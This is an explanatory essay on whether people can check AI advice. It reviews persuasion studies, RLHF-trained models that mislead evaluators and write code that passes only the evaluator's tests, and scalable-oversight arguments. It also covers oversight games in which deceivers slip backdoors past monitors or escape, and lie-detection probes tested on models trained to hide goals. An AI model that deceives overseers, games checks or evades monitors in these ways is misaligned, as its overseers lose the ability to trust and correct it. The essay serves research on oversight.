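Older studies were more encouraging. Jones and colleagues describe one from 2000 in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to recognise poor advisers without seeing the right answers. Anyone who roughly knows the period can spot the ignorance of an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450, much as a total of $300 exposed the faulty accounting program. An adviser's choice between two plausible answers reveals much less about his knowledge. An adviser who can talk may also explain away an answer that looks wrong.

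Conversation made bad advice harder to refuse. Some students in the third experiment saw only a message that gave a false answer as correct, without arguing for it. Overall, 17 percent switched to the false answer after the message, and 42 percent after a conversation. Among students who had watched the adviser get four questions wrong, 6 percent switched after the message and 21 percent after a conversation. This supports Scott Alexander's policy of distrusting convincing arguments in a field one doesn't understand, at least when the person making them has a bad record.

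Participants in the first two experiments were warned that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but this wasn't enough to protect them. Because everyone received the warning, the experiments can't show whether it helped a little. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking were the best at resisting persuasion, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that enjoying hard thinking protects people or that flattery persuades them.

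People might have found a human adviser easier to resist. In a fourth experiment, they relied on AI advisers 83 percent of the time and on human advisers 65 percent of the time, and a good record increased their trust in the AI more than their trust in humans. But these were short conversations about quiz questions, and the students had little to lose by being wrong. They might have argued harder if the advice had been about their own dental treatment.

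### Ignoring a good lie detector

People can also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with help from an AI model. The study scored them by AUC, the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

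| | Model alone | People with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate model | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People who had the accurate model wrongly rejected some of its confident accusations, and would have done much better by copying its judgements. But people who copied the inaccurate model would have done little better than guessing, so someone who can't tell which model she has can't know whether to copy it.

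### Training AI systems to win approval

In the chess games and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the advisers were following instructions to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn to mislead people without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, the model may learn to give more answers like them.

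They tested this with two kinds of task. In the first, 35 people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and could see the passage and the model's argument. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. They saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

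The training barely changed how often the models were right, but human evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbots. The table shows how often evaluators approved of wrong answers and how often they misjudged answers overall.

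| Task | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators in the first row were wrong more than half the time, so they did worse than if they had tossed a coin to choose between the two answers.

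Wen and colleagues checked whether people had become careless and found that they hadn't. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The people judging the programs were misled even though they were programmers.

Training made the models better at appearing correct. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators could partly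 check the programs by running them, but the model had learned to write programs that passed those checks.

The result for the passages reflects differences in time more than in expertise. Groups of three to five people arrived at the right answers after reading the same passages with no time limit. The evaluators could presumably have found many of those answers too if they'd had an hour, whereas more time would be less help to a patient reading an X-ray.

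None of this is lying in the sense used here, since nothing indicates that the models intended anyone to believe something false. A method that examines a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers deliberately built to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. A test designed to identify a deceiver may therefore miss bad advice given without any intent to deceive.

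In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the main result. They report major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post about the critique, they say they don't dispute the general idea that training a model on human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead people.

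If they are right, the study is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. Regardless of how the wrong answers came about, evaluators who were trying hard and were paid to be correct approved about half to 70 percent of them after the models' training.

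## People checking AI systems that know more than they do

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged short programs and answers about a single passage. AI developers hope to give AI systems much harder work, including alignment research, and to use results that the developers couldn't have produced themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

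### The argument for delegating hard work

The plan is for an AI system to propose solutions, and for people to check them with the help of other AI systems and throw out the bad ones. It depends on four premises:

1. An AI system can produce good solutions to problems that people can't solve.
2. People with AI help can tell good proposals from bad ones.
3. They will reject the bad proposals before acting on them.
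4. Enough good proposals will get through to be worth the trouble.

If all four are true, people can get useful work from a system they don't trust.

The first premise will probably become true if it isn't already, but perhaps only for systems that are also dangerous. A system that can solve alignment problems that people couldn't may also be able to mislead them about its solution. People would then have to rely on checking its work while alignment, the problem that makes checking necessary, was still unsolved.

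Leike doubts that unaided people could reliably reject bad alignment proposals from an AI system. He is optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating such proposals than at writing them. He also points out that if judging alignment proposals were no easier than writing them, people would have trouble recognising good ones by human researchers too. That is true, but human researchers rarely design a bad proposal to look safe.

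Christiano thinks the answer depends on how long the evaluation lasts. In a short evaluation, he says, fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, with well-informed critics looking for flaws, he expects good work to become easier than deception quite quickly, though this varies with the kind of work.

Wentworth has a counting argument against this. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like good alignment proposals to a careful reader, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A system that picked at random from the documents that look good would almost never pick one that works. Fewer documents would look good to a more careful reader, but they could still far outnumber the ones that work. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to human authors, and it isn't true that nearly all of their convincing work is worthless. Wentworth answered that human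 authors know something about how they arrived at their own proposals. Neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random, so these counts are weak evidence about real proposals. What the system was aiming at when it wrote the proposal matters more, and the reader can't see that on the page.

Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He claims that if an AI plan is powerful enough to end the danger from AI, people can't check it and then safely carry it out. He argues that a plan people couldn't have devised themselves must rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything it would do. If they could, in his view, the plan would have to come from a system weaker than they are in that field.

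This argument assumes that checkers have to trace all the effects. They don't for a mathematical proof, which they can verify even if they couldn't have found it. But carrying out a plan affects the world, and a checker who tests it only for the harms she has thought of may miss the one that matters. Alignment research falls between the two. People can try a training method on small systems first, but they may not learn whether it works on a much more capable system until they have built one. Yudkowsky hasn't proved that no checkable plan exists, but the fact that proofs can be checked doesn't give anyone such a plan.

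In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth predicts that alignment work done by AI will go wrong in important ways that aren't obvious, because the people delegating it don't understand what they want or what to pay attention to. One of his readers compares them to a customer who asks a programmer for an app. The customer can reject a version she dislikes and still be unable to say what she wants. A good programmer will raise questions she hadn't thought of, but then she is relying on the programmer. Wentworth still thinks there is a significant chance that people will succeed in outsourcing most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to usually work.

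The third premise can fail even if people are good judges. Max Thibodeaux took the rook in his chess game because he was short of time, and a company racing its competitors may be under similar time pressure. Some flaws also show up only once people act on the proposal.

The fourth premise looks safer, because rejecting a good proposal does little harm if the system can write another. So Leike cares more about not accepting bad proposals than about finding every good one. But if good proposals are rare, most proposals that pass even an excellent check may be bad. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good, and the check passes every good proposal and catches 99 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it will pass the good one and about ten bad ones, so a proposal that passes has only about a 9 percent chance of being good. One of Wentworth's readers suggests delegating only tasks whose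 results are especially easy to verify. This is sensible, but it may exclude much of the work people most need help with.

### How AI advisers differ from human ones

A person checking an AI system that answers in text can't see a face or hear a voice, but loses very little, because demeanour is a poor guide to lying.

Someone checking an AI system can do some things that a patient can't do with her dentist. She can ask the system the same question a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and it doesn't have to remember the earlier conversations. She can question copies of it separately and compare their answers. She can also record the numbers it computes internally while answering, although nobody knows how to read most of them.

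The copies are less useful as a second opinion. Two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and if the model is disposed to mislead her, its copy will be too. Models from different developers also have much in common, because they learn from much of the same text. EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, compared what two models from different companies knew about trivia. Overall, the models didn't know the answers to roughly 23 percent of the questions, but when one didn't know an answer, the other didn't either about 96 percent of the time. If their gaps had been independent, both would have been ignorant on about 5 percent of the questions, rather than the roughly 22 percent these results imply.

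AI systems can also produce arguments faster than people can examine them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change the minds of 6,923 participants in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

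The debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the speed and message length of the human debaters, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

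Many of the claims were false, and the listeners mostly couldn't tell. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing listeners' minds.

These participants were giving opinions on policy, and nobody had asked or paid them to find errors. Someone inspecting an AI system's research should do better, but the result gives reason to doubt that people will sense when an AI system is misleading them. Slowing the system down would give a checker more time to look things up, though in the experiment it only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a very good debater. The effect on opinions had mostly faded five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that wouldn't help someone who had to approve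 a proposal the same day.

### Critics that help people check

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried to help people check summaries of texts by training AI systems to point out flaws. The critiques helped people find even flaws that others had planted to mislead readers. The researchers also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques.

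In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI model to find bugs in computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. This is encouraging, but the people in these teams could read code, so the study doesn't show whether the model would help non-experts.

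Newer AI critics still invent flaws. For *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), researchers asked AI systems to review the text of scientific papers without the figures, and some of the reviews included specific, confident criticisms of the figures. Several strong systems, including GPT-5.2, also came closer than human reviewers did to repeating criticisms that the benchmark classed as wrong. *HalluPeer* (2026) warns that invented claims in reviews mislead the people who decide whether to accept a paper. Detecting these claims can require comparing evidence from several long, technical sections, which is the kind of work the critic was supposed to save people.

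One response is to have another AI system check the critic. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which the organisers of a large AI conference did this. A second model looked for problems in the AI-written reviews, but it didn't see the papers. It could notice a vague or contradictory comment, but it couldn't check a criticism against the paper.

A false criticism of a program wastes a few minutes if the person checking it can run the program and see that it works. If she can't test the criticism, she has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose a critic raises a serious objection to 90 percent of bad proposals and to 60 percent of sound ones. If half of all proposals are bad, an objection raises the probability that a proposal is bad from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If the critic objected to every proposal, an objection would leave the probability at 50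 percent.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI systems the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each, and asked for papers good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. A repeat of one project with a different model failed in similar ways.

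The AI systems had to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. In one project, the AI system had tried a few methods of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings and concluded that no method would work. The human expert called this "a huge leap", and the AI reviewer had objected that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't establish such a general conclusion.

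The AI reviewer rejected both papers, but both were bad, so we can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. It also listed the most serious faults among many small ones, and the AI systems treated them all as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the systems gave that verdict too much weight.

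A human reader might make the same mistakes with a long list of criticisms. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues human supervisors pay attention to. A supervisor who works through a critic's list may be less likely to notice a flaw missing from it than if she had started without a list.

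The human judges in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had no trouble recognising bad research, but they were experts who had spent months on the same questions and probably knew more about them than the AI systems did. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The AI systems didn't seem to be hiding anything. The researchers found no sign that the systems had misrepresented their data, and the systems often dropped exciting claims when the evidence no longer supported them. The experiment therefore shows that experts can reject an honest but weak paper from an AI system, but it doesn't test whether anyone could reject a dishonest paper that was brilliant.

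Even experts judge inconsistently when they have less at stake. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

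A critic or overseer that people can trust now may be much weaker than the systems it has to watch later. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much this matters by having AI models play four games against one another. In each game, one side tried to deceive and the other tried to catch or stop it.

The researchers gave every model two ratings for each game, one as a deceiver and one as an overseer. The ratings work as they do in chess, so an overseer rated 400 points below the deceiver should win one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers and choose the better one. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with its general rating, and level off once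 it played as well as possible.

In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. In the game about computer code, general ability helped the side hiding malicious behaviour more than it helped the inspector, mainly because weaker models often failed to write a working program. When the program worked, more capable models were no more likely to get it past the inspector.

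A much more capable model is easier to oversee in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Suppose a game gives an overseer an 800-point rating advantage over an equally capable deceiver, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If the deceiver is 1,000 points more capable than the overseer, it has a 200-point advantage, and the overseer wins only 24 percent of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer has a 300-point advantage and wins 85 percent of the time. Both overseers have to win, and the chance of that is 72 percent.

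Results in the four real games were less favourable. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the most capable deceiver is 400 general points above the first overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the deceiver's answers about ten times in 11. The estimates already assume the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
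| Mafia | Work out, with other players, which one is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50 percent of the time. Success rates fall further when the deceiver is stronger.

These numbers come from lines that the researchers fitted to the results, and no model went through the chain of steps. All the players were AI models following instructions to deceive or to catch deceivers, so the results don't measure how well people would do. Except in Mafia, the overseers also worked alone. A person who could run the code, consult records and take a week over it might do better than a model that reads the program once. Even so, a method that works when the gap is small could fail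 badly when it is larger, and tests on today's models might give little warning.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the gap

For some checking methods, mathematicians can prove a limit on what a liar can achieve, and the limit holds no matter how much more he knows than the person checking him. The proofs always have conditions.

| Method | What greater ability can't give a liar | What the method still needs |
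|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check and interactive proofs | A better chance of passing off a false claim | A claim stated in mathematics, and random choices that he can't foresee |
| Proofs in Lean | A way to prove a false statement, if the kernel is sound | A formal statement that means what the reader thinks it means |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A win against an honest opponent who has far less computing power | An argument written out in steps that a person can judge |
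| Prover–estimator debate | An average gain from false claims | An opponent with comparable computing power, and correct human rulings on small claims |
| Peer prediction | A higher expected score than honesty gives | Other experts who are honest and have similar prior beliefs |

In prover–estimator debate, the gap in ability that matters is between the two AI systems. Developers have some control over this gap because they can give both sides the same model, but they have much less control over how capable their own staff are.

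Most of the difficulty for alignment research is in the last column. A computer can check a proof that a training method satisfies a formal definition of safety, but people still have to decide whether the definition includes everything they care about.

### Detecting lies from inside a model

All these methods judge a system's output. Researchers also try to detect whether the system believes what it says, which might expose a lie even when the person checking doesn't understand the subject at all.

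In one approach, the researcher asks a model a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions after it has answered, and trains a simple classifier to recognise the pattern of replies that tends to follow a lie. Another approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researcher collects activations from examples of lies and honest statements and trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The "Did you lie?" method combines the two approaches. As *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes it, the researcher asks the model that question after its answer and applies the probe to the activations at the point where the model replies yes or no.

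Early results were good, but some were weaker when rechecked. One group reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73 percent.

Most of these tests used models that researchers had told to lie. The results might differ for a model that had learned during training to hide something. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from AI models, tested detectors on both kinds of lie and found that in many settings they did little better than guessing.

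Cooney and colleagues built their own test. They trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One kind of model behaves as though every user is a woman. If the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to the bakery, it uses the feminine forms. Its written reasoning says that the user is female, but when she asks whether it knows her gender, it says that it has no information about that. (A user who knew some French might catch this lie herself.)

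The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. On models instructed to lie, detectors that used activations or the probabilities of particular replies typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models with trained secrets, two earlier methods fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the new "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.65. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only secrets that showed up in the reasoning.

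Adding a follow-up question doesn't reliably help a probe either. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that the question improved detection for one family of models on some datasets and slightly worsened it for another.

A more recent paper, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), reports a much better result. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations, most of them artificial, in which the assistant either did or didn't contradict something established earlier. They then tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the two sets of conversations looked alike. The probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the true ones.

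Nobody could have done this by reading the conversations, however much they knew. If one denial in ten were a lie and these rates held, about 78 percent of the denials that the probe flagged would be lies, compared with 12 percent for a person judging another person's honesty with average accuracy. But the researchers had given the models their goals and knew which model had which. They have no model whose hidden goal arose on its own, so they can't test whether the probe would work as well on one.

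### A contest for lie detectors

In July 2026 two research groups, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, ran a month-long contest called Aletheia's Quest to find the best lie detector for AI models. Nineteen teams entered. In one part, detectors could use only conversations with the suspect model and a small AI judge, and in the other they could also read the model's activations. EleutherAI, which has published an account of the contest, led for most of the month, but SAIN Groningen overtook it on the last day.

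| | Conversation only | Activations as well |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's AUC | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| SAIN Groningen's AUC | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

These are scores on the public leaderboard. The organisers planned to settle the final ranking on data that the teams hadn't seen.

EleutherAI's judge had 9 billion parameters and the suspects had between 27 and 120 billion, but the judge caught their lies mostly by checking facts. It answered each question before seeing the suspect's reply, then looked for false claims in the reply. Most people could catch many of the lies, such as a statement that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. EleutherAI says it is unclear how well a judge weaker than the suspect would detect lies when doing so requires weighing evidence or exercising judgement.

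EleutherAI also found that an AI judge can sometimes detect a lie whose wording contains no clue. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model apologized and said it didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 and true for the rest. Three AI judges did better than chance, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.76. The judges seem to have assumed that the model could answer roughly the same questions they could. Using only whether a judge could answer the question correctly to predict lies gave an AUC of about 0.82.

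A person could use the same method on a doctor who claimed not to know what a fever was. The method stops working when the expert knows things that the judge doesn't, because the judge will then believe a false "I don't know." So the contest's best scores don't show that these detectors would still work when the capability gap is wide.

The probes didn't depend on the judge's knowledge, but they were erratic. EleutherAI tested five of them on a wide range of datasets, and each gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset, scoring lies as less suspicious than honest answers. Those results would mislead anyone who didn't know the probe had reversed.

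### What does a model believe?

Anyone building a lie detector needs examples of lies to train and test it on, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. We can usually tell what a person believes, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give three reasons why we often can't with AI models.

A false statement may be a learned response rather than an attempt to deceive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

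A model that gives a false answer may also be playing a part. In one widely used test, the model is cast as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility that has been breached, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, and described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze as a novelist would. The test counts this as dishonest, but a model playing a character who lies isn't lying to the user.

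Finally, instructions can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it stuck to the claim so firmly that they thought it might have believed it. If so, it was wrong about its name but wasn't lying.

Researchers usually avoid these problems by asking the model the same question without any pressure to lie. Liars' Bench, for instance, counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). This method works for questions about capital cities, but it assumes that the model believes the same thing in both conversations. The definition also doesn't require the model to intend to deceive. EleutherAI quotes a reply from the collection that would fool nobody, in which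 the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that failed on those models may have failed because there was no lie to detect. A detector's success would be just as hard to interpret, because it might have picked up some other difference between the models.

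They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker one is that a detector will give auditors a useful reason to look more closely, even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying. They consider this plausible. The stronger one is that a detector could justify high confidence, say 95 percent or more, that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They think current methods are far from achieving this. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later results make the stronger hope look less remote, but they don't remove a circularity that Cooney and colleagues point out. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie, so they can test a detector only on lies they could have found without it.
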